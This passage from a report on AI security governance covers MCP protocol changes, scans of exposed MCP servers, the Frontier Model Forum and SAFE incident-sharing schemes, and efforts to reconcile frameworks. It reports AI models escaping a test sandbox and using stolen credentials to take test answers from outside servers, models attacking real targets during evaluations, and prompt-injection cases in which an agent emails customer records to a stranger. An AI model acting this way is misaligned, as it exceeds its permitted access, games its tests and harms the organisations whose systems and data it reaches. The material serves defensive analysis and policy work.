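CoSAI wrote its paper for the June and November 2025 versions of MCP. In early December 2026, there was still no sign of CoSAI's planned second version of the paper.

The delay matters because some of the advice is out of date. OAuth has to identify the application asking for access, but developers can't register every AI application with every server in advance. For these cases, CoSAI recommends dynamic client registration, which lets an application register itself automatically. The July 2026 version of MCP discourages this method, which MCP will eventually drop, in favour of a public document in which each application describes itself. CoSAI also mentions "roots", a feature that tells a server which folders it should work in, as a way to help isolate servers. The July version discourages new uses of roots.

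The July version also creates risks that CoSAI's paper was published too early to cover. A request now includes the tool's name in both its header and its body. A gateway can check the header quickly, but it may let a call through if the header names a harmless search tool and the body names one that deletes files, so the server has to compare the two. SC Media attributes this warning to the internet company Akamai, which also warned that attackers could tamper with information that is now held by clients instead of servers.

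### What scans of real servers found

The largest academic scan comes from researchers at Fudan and Central South universities. Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 possible MCP servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices. They then sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. In a random sample of 100, only one turned out not to be an MCP server. In their results, published in May 2026, the servers divided as follows:

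| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The researchers looked at a random selection of the servers with no check, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, gave access to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use, but anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

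OAuth didn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, at least one in every server. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6 percent of the servers. Many of the flaws could let an attacker read private information or take over an account.

These percentages don't apply to OAuth servers in general. The sample included only servers that offered dynamic client registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers did, and it excluded 316 that couldn't be tested because they were behind strict company access controls. The sampled servers were probably less well protected than those 316.

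Padilla, an independent security researcher, scanned servers in July 2026 and went further by testing their tools. He confirmed 640 servers and tested 414, of which 91.8 percent had no OAuth, though some of these may have used API keys instead. The university scan's figure was 69.55 percent. The two scans found their servers in different ways, so the difference is not evidence that security got worse between May and July.

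Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and tools that could read files outside their intended folder. He also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control. The tool count is the best available measure of excessive permissions, but because it counts tools rather than servers, a few servers with many tools could account for much of it.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in his third scan, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. He takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review. It could equally mean that many were short experiments, which would make the figures for missing authentication less alarming. Those figures count a student's weekend project the same as a company's permanent server, which matters far more.

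Exposed credentials are harder to measure. The closest figure comes from the university scan, which found that 29 percent of servers rely on fixed tokens or API keys. A stolen token or key may keep working until somebody replaces it, but the scan didn't count how many had leaked. OWASP must therefore have had some basis other than these scans for putting leaked secrets first in its MCP list.

Both scans also leave out servers on people's own computers and most servers inside company networks. Earlier studies looked at more code, including one that covered 67,057 entries in MCP directories, but Padilla points out that they didn't contact the running servers. They could therefore miss protections that a developer added or removed when putting the code online.

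### Whether the guidance was missing

Most of these weaknesses are gaps in practice, because guidance on how to avoid them already existed. OWASP and others had warned about SQL injection for decades before MCP existed, and the protocol had included instructions for using OAuth for more than a year by the time of the scans. The company with the open customer database had made a mistake.

Server-side request forgery comes closer to a coverage gap. In one case, Padilla could apparently make a server contact its cloud provider's internal service, which may hold credentials. CoSAI has no entry for this, but *MCP-38* and OWASP's general guidance for web applications both cover it, so a developer who used CoSAI's paper alongside ordinary web security advice would not have missed it.

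Dynamic client registration is the best evidence that the guidance itself was flawed. The March 2025 version of MCP said developers should support it, the November version made it a fallback, and CoSAI recommended it in January 2026 for applications that couldn't register in advance. Six months later, the protocol discouraged its use. A developer who followed the early advice could have adopted the feature that failed most often in the university tests. However, the tests found faults in how particular servers used the method, so the developers who built those servers share the blame.

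The MCP specification warns that clients should not trust tool descriptions from unknown servers, and CoSAI and MCP-38 both explain tool poisoning and prompt injection in detail, but none of them provides a complete defence against these attacks.

None of the scans shows what the developers had read or when they built their servers, so the scans can't show how many owners of open servers wrongly believed that MCP required a login by default.

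### Changing the defaults

Developers have to find CoSAI's paper, read it and carry out its recommendations, which is a lot to ask because the paper doesn't rank them. It lists basic steps, such as keeping an inventory of servers, alongside a requirement to run servers and clients on special hardware that isolates them from the rest of the machine. A small company that can't do everything gets little help in deciding what to do first.

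A change to the protocol can reach developers who never read security guidance, because most build on ready-made software kits. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that the four main kits supported the July version on the day it came out. Together, the main kits get close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so there are far fewer developers than downloads, but probably still far more developers than readers of a 26-page paper.

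One of the July changes shows how this can work. After a user logs in, an authorisation server sends the client a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. A client that uses several authorisation servers could mix them up and send the code to one that an attacker controls. Under the new rules, the client must check which server issued the code before using it. If a software kit does this automatically, developers get the protection by updating the kit, even if they don't know about the attack.

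The effect is still limited. Operators have to update old servers themselves, and MCP will support discouraged features for at least twelve months. Dynamic client registration still works for now. Most importantly, the July version didn't change the default that leaves 40 percent of servers with no check on who uses them. A developer can install the newest kit, follow the specification and still publish a server that anyone can use.

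Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the July version shifts the job of enforcing security from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. The mismatch between headers and bodies is an example. Developers need written advice about these duties quickly, which is a reason for CoSAI to publish its second version soon.

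The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends clearer specifications and better testing tools, as well as careful programming, so that systems are secure by default.

The companies that host servers may have more influence than the protocol or the advice. Padilla notes that popular hosting services give each new server a public address without requiring a login. If they required a login by default, most accidental exposures like that of the customer database would probably not happen on those services. Inside a company, a gateway can similarly reject any call without a valid token, whatever the individual server does.

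No one has yet directly measured whether the July changes made servers safer. The university scan came before them, and Padilla finished his in the month they came out. A new scan could compare the same servers before and after they update. Even that comparison would be difficult for CoSAI's paper, because no one can tell from a running server whether its developer read the paper.

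## Sharing incidents: the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance

The people who write threat lists depend on companies to report attacks, and both ATLAS's case studies and OWASP's incident data come largely from voluntary disclosures. If ten companies each stop the same new attack and tell nobody, it may not appear on any list, and other companies will have no warning.

The usual way of reporting security flaws doesn't suit AI agents well. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can fix it and publish a notice with a CVE number. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that there is nothing to patch or number when an agent finds access it shouldn't have and uses it (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, such as an agent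 trying and failing to get past a limit, because companies don't publish them.

### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

Companies hold back for several reasons:

- Legal exposure: A frank report of a company's own failure is evidence that a customer or regulator could use against it.
- Reputation: The company that reports an incident gets the bad publicity, while a competitor with the same problem can stay silent.
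- Competition law: The companies with most to learn from each other are often direct rivals, and the law limits what rivals may agree on in private. They also want to protect trade secrets.
- Help to attackers: A working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, especially if nobody has a reliable fix.

Keeping reports confidential helps protect companies' reputations and keep information from attackers. It does little to protect them from lawsuits, since a court can order a company to hand over confidential records. Private meetings between rivals may also make the competition problem worse. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share. The Forum itself has kept its group small and settled the legal terms in advance.

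### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI developers set up in July 2023 to work on large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Its executive director told a US congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

All the members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, after about a year of work with their lawyers on its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes it as voluntary and narrow, aimed at risks to national security and public safety. It covers three kinds of information:

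| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, data poisoning |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting autonomously |

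The last category goes beyond most of the frameworks described so far, which cover attacks on AI systems but not what a model might enable someone to do. For example, a developer that found its new model unexpectedly good at breaking into networks could warn the others before they released models of similar ability.

While preparing the agreement, the Forum tested briefings on work that members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data for handling "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher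 or an attacker.

The Forum says this work has supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gives no figures and no example of an attack that a member stopped because of a warning. It also hasn't published the full agreement. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment broadly favourable to the Forum, notes that outsiders therefore can't tell whether or how members would enforce it.

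The Forum's most specific use on record is against adversarial distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary on an April 2026 Bloomberg report, describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that do this. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says a copy may reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with far less computing power.

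Copying can be a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. It also costs the three companies money, since cheap copies push prices down. They had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, so this case is weak evidence of whether a member would tell its rivals about an embarrassing failure of its own. A competition regulator might also want to examine their cooperation, because the three companies are competitors.

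Deployers get little directly from the agreement. A bank that runs an agent on a member's model may benefit if the developer improves the model, but it can't see the shared reports or use them to configure its own tools. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, but its list of updates on sharing doesn't yet include any results from this.

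### The launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes serious incidents at two Forum members in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from servers at Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three models had attacked real targets during evaluations because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

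NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance between these two disclosures, on 27 July, with roughly two dozen founding members. By 4 August it had more than 120, including BlackRock, Capital One, Intel and Visa. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI were still absent when The Stack reported on the alliance in early September.

The alliance wants to build an "open defensive stack", a set of models, tools and techniques that anyone can inspect, change and run on their own machines. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, argues that security depends on the whole system around a model, including the agent's software, identity and permissions, and the means of stopping it.

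Members have contributed tools for several of these parts. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*, NVIDIA supplied OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can reach, and Garak, which scans language models for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Amazon supplied Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Microsoft's tools let testers turn what they learn from an incident into a repeatable check. Some contributions, such as Hugging Face's Safetensors, are older projects.

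The alliance also calls open models and open weights "foundational to secure AI" and invites members to help shape guidance for regulators. Open models suit NVIDIA, which sells the chips needed to run them, but they compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. This may be part of the reason the two companies stayed out. They don't seem to object to the Linux Foundation, since both, along with Google, contributed to the $12.5 million in grants for open-source security that it announced in March 2026.

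### Who runs the alliance

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, criticised the new Open Secure AI Alliance for lacking a charter. Without one, a company considering membership can't tell who approves documents, how members vote or whether NVIDIA can overrule them. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes its own AI security frameworks, so it has some stake in criticising a newcomer, but anyone can check whether a charter exists.

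Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, also found it troubling that one company largely directed the group, and quoted the technology publisher Alan Shimel, who had said at the launch that the group needed "one neutral home".

On 2 September, five weeks after its launch, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which also hosts OpenSSF. The Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move in a press release on 14 September. The move should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to contribute, because the host is now a non-profit with long experience of shared projects.

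It answers only part of the criticism. The alliance promises "neutral governance", but in early September its website showed no charter, board or voting rules, though it had a form for joining and a list of partners. CoSAI's rules favour its sponsors, but they are public, and outsiders can see which companies have a seat.

### How SAFE would work

The alliance's most original proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that involve AI. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced it on 4 August and credited the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. Developers, deployers, cloud companies, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part. Governments could attend as observers but would have no control.

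Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), Cybersecurity Dive and Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describe the details of the draft. An incident would go through these steps:

1. **Decide whether to report.** A member must report if its AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission or exposes confidential information. The same applies if the system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members must also report certain near misses.
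2. **Preserve the evidence.** This includes prompts, the agent's tool calls, its permissions and credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and a full timeline.
3. **Warn those affected.** The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible, and tells customers within 72 hours if there is a credible chance that their data has leaked.
4. **Report to SAFE.** A first confidential report is due within four business days.
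5. **Publish the facts.** The member publishes a preliminary report within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it, and gives an update on repairs within 90 days.
6. **Look for patterns.** SAFE compares incidents to find controls that keep failing. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether a cloud or testing partner had done something that made an assumed protection ineffective.
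7. **Publish guidance.** SAFE turns what it has learned into recommendations, tests, detection rules and recommended settings that others can use.

Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report its incident because its models entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July, according to Justin Philip Flores in a comment on an article about SAFE. If the deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due by 22 July, its public report by 15 August and its update on repairs by 14 October. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so the first deadline would not have made it act sooner.

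The draft would have made more difference to what OpenAI had to preserve and explain. It also requires a company to report an incident even if the company or its model believed that the target was simulated. For cases where an AI system accidentally reaches real systems, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, having someone independent check that the test is isolated, and stopping the agent automatically if its permitted scope is unclear. An independent check might well have caught the configuration error in Anthropic's tests.

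Security engineers already know all of these measures. SAFE would contribute evidence of which ones fail most often in practice, which could help a company with limited time decide what to do first. CoSAI's unranked list of MCP controls and OWASP's mostly opinion-based ranking lack this kind of evidence.

The July incidents also offer some evidence that sharing incidents helps. Flores says Anthropic began checking its own logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. If so, the disclosure led Anthropic to discover a similar problem within ten days. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers autonomous behaviour and cyberattacks by models, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI warned the other members before going public.

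### The comparison with aviation

SAFE's supporters compare it to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting that he had briefly entered restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. He filed the report because NASA would protect his identity, could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the matter. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity from a penalty.

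SAFE, by contrast, has no formal legal protection for companies that report, according to Axios. The newsletter of the software company TinyFish quotes a line from the draft: "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A lawyer suing a company could therefore demand the records it had preserved for SAFE, so the duty to preserve evidence may deter the companies with the most to hide from joining.

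Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but it is easier to favour sharing before having to file a damaging report. Giving AI companies immunity would also be harder to justify than giving it to pilots, who risk losing their licences over honest mistakes. If a company escapes liability, the people it harmed may go uncompensated. A narrower rule might bar lawyers from using the report itself in court but still let them use the underlying facts and logs.

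In a second comparison, NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent, which can see everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. In the United States, flight recorders mainly help a separate agency with legal powers investigate accidents, while NASA's system collects voluntary reports of smaller problems. SAFE would do both jobs without the investigators' powers or NASA's promise of immunity. Separating them might work better, with a short, anonymous form for near misses and full evidence only for cases where somebody was harmed.

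Accascina's main objection is that no public institution like NASA would run the exchange. He also worries that a company might delay publication to protect its reputation and call this a safety measure. He proposes keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone outside the company can review. This seems sensible. The draft's 30-day report has broad exceptions, and a company's lawyers could probably find a legal reason for silence in most serious cases.

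SAFE appears not to have started. The alliance's website still listed it as a request for comments in early September, and by early December there was no sign of an approved version, a first report or recommendation.

### Responding inside one organisation

CoSAI's AI Incident Response Framework covers what an organisation should do when an attack hits its own AI system. It adapts the usual stages of incident response, such as preparation, detection, containment and recovery. Slides by the Frontier Model Forum distinguish incident response from incident reporting, which happens afterwards and usually involves a company informing an authority.

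Suppose an AI support agent reads an injected instruction and emails customer records to a stranger. A security team following its usual routine might isolate the server and search it for malicious software, but it would find none. The team would need to cut off the agent's access to email, find the text containing the instruction, and check whether the agent had saved that text in its memory, because if it had, restarting the agent would not solve the problem.

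The team can do this only if it was already recording what the agent read and which tools it called. SAFE would need the same records, so a company that prepares well for its own incidents can also send more useful reports. CoSAI's framework and SAFE complement each other here, but could overlap at SAFE's last step, because the alliance also plans to publish guidance on responding to incidents.

### A closed group or an open alliance

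*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven features by which such systems differ. They include who reports, what counts as an incident, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. On most of these, the Forum and SAFE made opposite choices:

| Feature | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE, as proposed |
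|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Managing large-scale risks to the public | Learning from AI security failures |
| Who reports | Six developers | Any member, including deployers and researchers |
| Who receives reports | Other members | SAFE, plus the organisations affected |
| What they report | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and certain near misses |
| Obligation | Voluntary | Members accept duties and deadlines, with no known penalties |
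| Confidentiality | Information stays among members | First report confidential, later report usually public |
| Result | Guidance and test data, some too sensitive to publish | Public recommendations, tests and detection rules |

A small group has advantages for sharing dangerous information. Six companies can agree on legal terms and know who has seen a file, and a leaked jailbreak would be fairly easy to trace. An alliance that has more than 120 members and is open to newcomers is a poor place to share a method of making a biological weapon or an attack that nobody can yet stop.

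A broad exchange is much better suited to most incidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong database or sending a file to a stranger. The thousands of organisations running similar agents need to know about these incidents, but they are outside the Forum. The Forum's members may also see only part of what went wrong, because the deployer chose the agent's tools and permissions.

SAFE's weakness is that important developers are missing. As the victim, Hugging Face could have reported July's intrusion, but OpenAI had the prompts and the record of what its models did. Without the developer, SAFE would learn what the damage was but little about what caused it. For a similar reason, Cybersecurity Dive doubts that the guidelines will gain much support while OpenAI and Anthropic stay out.

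The memberships of the main groups overlap in an awkward way:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | CoSAI | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cisco | No | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes | Yes |

CoSAI is the only one that all seven have joined, so it would have been a natural place for a shared exchange. Its members already had a contract, a hosting organisation and a workstream for defenders. The alliance's work on agents' identities, permissions and supply chains also largely overlaps with CoSAI's. On these subjects, a second coalition mainly gives security teams another set of documents and tools to compare, although working code may be more useful to them than another paper.

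If SAFE does collect near misses from deployers and publish the lessons, it will add coverage that neither CoSAI nor the Forum provides. Muncaster also quotes Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher who expects shared evidence to reduce duplicated work. That is plausible if most companies report to the same place.

Two separate exchanges could cause worse fragmentation than two threat lists, because outsiders can't combine confidential databases the way they can compare OWASP's list with ATLAS. If the Forum knew of three similar failures and SAFE knew of three more, each might dismiss its own three as bad luck and miss a pattern that would be obvious from all six. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but the Forum's confidentiality rules may prevent them from passing on what they learn there.

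The Forum has said it wants its practices to work with other reporting systems where appropriate. As a modest first step, the Forum and SAFE could use the same definition of an incident and the same basic form, so that they could at least exchange anonymous counts of which controls had failed. This would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to join the alliance, or the Forum to reveal any jailbreaks.

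## Reconciling the frameworks: MOSAIC and the CSET study

Published guidance is easier to reconcile than confidential incident reports, because anyone can read and compare it. Two recent projects have tried to reconcile guidance on AI security. In MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), the organisations that write the guidance coordinate their work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, merged 52 documents into a single set of recommendations.

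### What MOSAIC has promised and delivered

MOSAIC began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, Virginia. Rob van der Veer, who founded the OWASP AI Exchange, led it, and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, co-hosted. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* lists eight founding initiatives: NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS, the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and two OWASP projects, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project. Any other mature AI security initiative can join. MITRE is the most obvious absence, since so many frameworks link to its ATLAS.

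SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) quotes van der Veer as saying that MOSAIC's job is "not to build another framework" but to connect the existing ones. The members plan to agree on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk, and to tell each other what they are working on. Sharing plans could save more work than agreeing on definitions. For example, OWASP and CoSAI have each written a list of MCP threats, and they might have written one together if they had shared their plans.

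Three weeks later, CIS's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) announced that MOSAIC would also publish "clear, practical best practices". If these are new recommendations rather than a guide to what the members already publish, MOSAIC will have produced another framework.

MOSAIC's members remain fully independent, which probably made it easy for them to join but leaves MOSAIC with no way to settle a disagreement. NIST's switch to "super intelligence" came more than six months after the members had agreed to work on common definitions, and it left them without a shared name for their subject.

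In a May message to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (2026), van der Veer said that at best many organisations would join MOSAIC and speak with "one voice", and at worst it would be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, plus a list of issues to settle. He also asked the board to approve the project quickly, because he didn't want other organisations to start rival repositories.

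So far the results are closer to his worst case. In June, MOSAIC had a website and a public repository with a roadmap and discussions, but OWASP listed no releases there. CIS had said working groups would start immediately and address terminology first, but by early December there was no sign of agreed definitions. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* lists plans to align with the international committee that writes ISO's AI standards. The most substantial product connected with MOSAIC is a set of links between frameworks, which the AI Exchange released in beta at the launch. It runs on OpenCRE, a platform older than MOSAIC.

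### How OpenCRE links frameworks

OpenCRE (Open Common Requirement Enumeration) is an OWASP project that van der Veer started with Spyros Gasteratos. It links each framework to shared topics, or nodes, instead of matching frameworks with each other directly.

OpenCRE's *Common Requirements Enumeration Application* gives the example of session time-outs, which log people out of a website after a certain time. The time-out node links to the relevant rules in several standards, along with testing guides and advice for programmers. A reader who starts from any of these can find the others. Nodes also link to each other, so they can move from time-outs to the broader subject of session management.

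A new framework needs only one set of links to the nodes, however many other frameworks OpenCRE already includes.

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre began using OpenCRE in its web application guidelines in 2024. *National Cyber Security Centre updates its security guidelines* (2024), from Software Improvement Group, where van der Veer works, quotes the centre's Koen Sandbrink as saying an organisation that already complies with another standard does "not have to take the same measure twice". This is true only if both standards require the same measure.

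### What a link can hide

Prompt injection is a good test, because almost every framework mentions it. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* has a section on direct prompt injection, and the matching OpenCRE node leads to three other entries:

| Entry | What it covers | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Exchange, direct prompt injection | A user who tries to fool the model | Leaves indirect injection to a separate section |
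| OWASP LLM list, prompt injection | Direct and indirect injection, deliberate or accidental | Much broader |
| MITRE ATLAS, LLM prompt injection | A technique that attackers use | Leaves out accidents, since ATLAS covers only attackers |
| OWASP cheat sheet on preventing prompt injection | Ways to defend a system | Describes defences, not a threat |

Suppose a company tests its chatbot by typing in hostile prompts, fixes the problems it finds and marks the node as done. If it then follows the link to OWASP's LLM list and marks that entry as done too, it will have skipped indirect injection, the method behind EchoLeak. OWASP describes direct and indirect injection separately, so somebody who reads both entries will notice the gap, but somebody working from a spreadsheet of links may miss it.

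Links can also go out of date without breaking. SC Media reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, but by 2025 had widened its description and distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect attacks. A link from 2023 would still lead to the right heading, but the description under it would have a different meaning.

GCVE's *CWE 1427*, the entry for prompt injection, describes a flaw in how a product builds its prompts, which leaves the model unable to tell a user's input from the developer's instructions. A programmer could reasonably conclude that building the prompts better would fix it. But the AI Exchange warns that nobody can solve prompt injection in the model alone, and advises companies to limit the damage a successful attack can do. A crosswalk that treated the two as equivalent would match an apparently fixable bug with a danger that companies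 have to plan for.

Differences in strictness are harder to spot. The AI Exchange recommends monitoring how people use a model. It finds that ISO 27002, a general catalogue of security controls, covers logging and monitoring but gives no details on AI attack patterns, and that ISO/IEC 42001 covers monitoring only in abstract terms. For agents, the AI Exchange suggests recording every tool call, whether a person approved it, and what the agent wrote to its memory. A company could probably satisfy the ISO 27002 control with ordinary server logs and still be unable to work out what its agent had done.

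"Least privilege" can mean several things too. The AI Exchange describes three versions of it, using an assistant that summarises email:

- The assistant has the same rights as the user, so it may be able to send email as well as read it.
- The assistant has only the rights its task requires, so it can read email but not send it.
- Each part of the assistant has only the rights it needs at that moment, so the part that writes the summary can't reach the mail server at all.

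Three frameworks could each require a different version, and a crosswalk could link all three versions to one node. An attacker who planted an instruction in an email could get past the first version much more easily than the third.

The AI Exchange handles this problem with a short note on what each ISO standard lacks. A crosswalk could also label every link as equivalent, broader, narrower or only related, so that software could warn a company before it skipped a control. Adding these labels would take experts much longer than making unlabeled links. OWASP's *OpenCRE* has settings for language models and for embeddings, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare passages. These could help people find possible matches, but two passages with similar wording may still differ in strictness.

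Crosswalks have started to multiply too. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) mapped 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, creating up to 1,275 combinations to check and keep current. Its purpose differs somewhat from OpenCRE's because it starts from OWASP's own lists of risks. But both come from OWASP, and a security team now has to choose a crosswalk as well as frameworks.

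### How CSET merged 52 documents

*Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy et al., 2025) tried to replace the original documents with a single one, whereas a crosswalk leaves them as they are. It collected 52 frameworks, voluntary standards and guides from governments, standards bodies, industry groups, think tanks and universities, which together contained 7,741 recommendations. It used quantitative and qualitative methods to group the recommendations, condense them to 258 and develop ways to validate the result.

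The CSET study also gives each of its 258 recommendations an "AI score" showing how much of its content comes from AI-specific guidance. An organisation with a good security programme can use the scores to see which advice is new and which it may already follow.

CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* divides the recommendations into 34 topics:

| Category | Number of topics | Examples |
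|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Risk management, supply chain, staff training |
| Safety | 10 | Fairness, testing, effects on society |
| Security | 10 | Access control, vulnerabilities, physical security |
| Privacy | 2 | Handling personal information |
| Detection and response | 4 | Logging, incident response |

No single document covered all of this. CSET calculated that an organisation would need more than 900 recommendations from at least seven frameworks to come close.

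This is one of the few available figures for the burden of fragmented guidance. It shows that guidance on running AI responsibly is spread across many documents, but not that a company needs seven frameworks to secure a chatbot. Only 14 of the 34 topics fall under security or detection and response. A security team doesn't need a framework on fairness or a company's effects on society, so it could probably manage with fewer than seven. CSET also set the scope by combining all 52 documents, which made it likely that each one would cover only part of it.

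### Contradiction or repetition

CSET's results point mainly to repetition and partial coverage in the frameworks, not contradiction. On average, CSET combined thirty of the original recommendations into one, which would have been difficult if they had disagreed about much. This suggests that teams need a shorter list more than they need someone to decide which framework is right.

In a follow-up, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, write that recommendations "often overlap and at times conflict", but they don't count the conflicts. They describe five problems with existing guidance:

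- There is too much of it.
- It comes from many separate sources, which overlap and sometimes conflict.
- The language is often hard to understand.
- It sets goals without explaining how to reach them.
- It gives the same advice to very different organisations.

Only the second involves contradiction, and only partly. A merged framework can help with the first three, but simply combining the originals would keep the last two.

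Merging recommendations can also hide disagreements. If one document says that an agent should have the same permissions as its user and another says that it should have fewer, a merged recommendation to "limit access" fits both. The documents would look consistent, but a company couldn't tell from the merged version which rule to follow. CSET's figures are therefore good evidence that the documents overlap, but weaker evidence that they rarely conflict.

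### From recommendations to tasks

The 2026 follow-up addresses the shortage of practical detail. Crichton and colleagues split the 258 recommendations into pairs of an action and the thing it applies to. For example, the recommendation that an organisation define its mission, develop a strategy and align its IT projects and systems with its goals became four pairs, including "develop strategy". This recommendation, like some of the others, is general enough to apply just as well to a company with no AI.

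There were 814 pairs in total, about three per recommendation, which Crichton and colleagues grouped into 232 steps. For each step, the guide lists the project stage, the part of the organisation it concerns, the teams likely to be involved and where to find detailed instructions, so a privacy specialist can go straight to the steps on data and a personnel manager to those on hiring and training. The guide draws on more than 1,200 resources.

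CSET stopped collecting material in late 2025, too early to include CoSAI's paper on MCP or the protocol's July 2026 revision. It calls the guide a snapshot, but argues that much of the advice will last because AI systems are still software. The guide names the teams that will probably be involved in a step but doesn't assign exact roles, because companies organise themselves differently. That is sensible for a general guide, but a company still has to decide who will do the work, and the guide offers little help in dividing tasks with suppliers.

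CSET plans a third phase that will adapt the advice to particular uses of AI. *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises* acknowledges that CSET's full guidance is probably still burdensome for smaller organisations. It advises them to start with a limited use of AI, consider renting a model rather than running their own, and give the system access only to what it needs. Its three priorities for them are to control what data goes into outside AI tools, protect the infrastructure, and test the model.

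This advice is much easier for a small firm to use than 232 steps. It also suggests that such a firm needed help choosing what to do first more than it needed the frameworks merged. CSET made that choice by leaving out most of its own recommendations.

### The case for one common baseline

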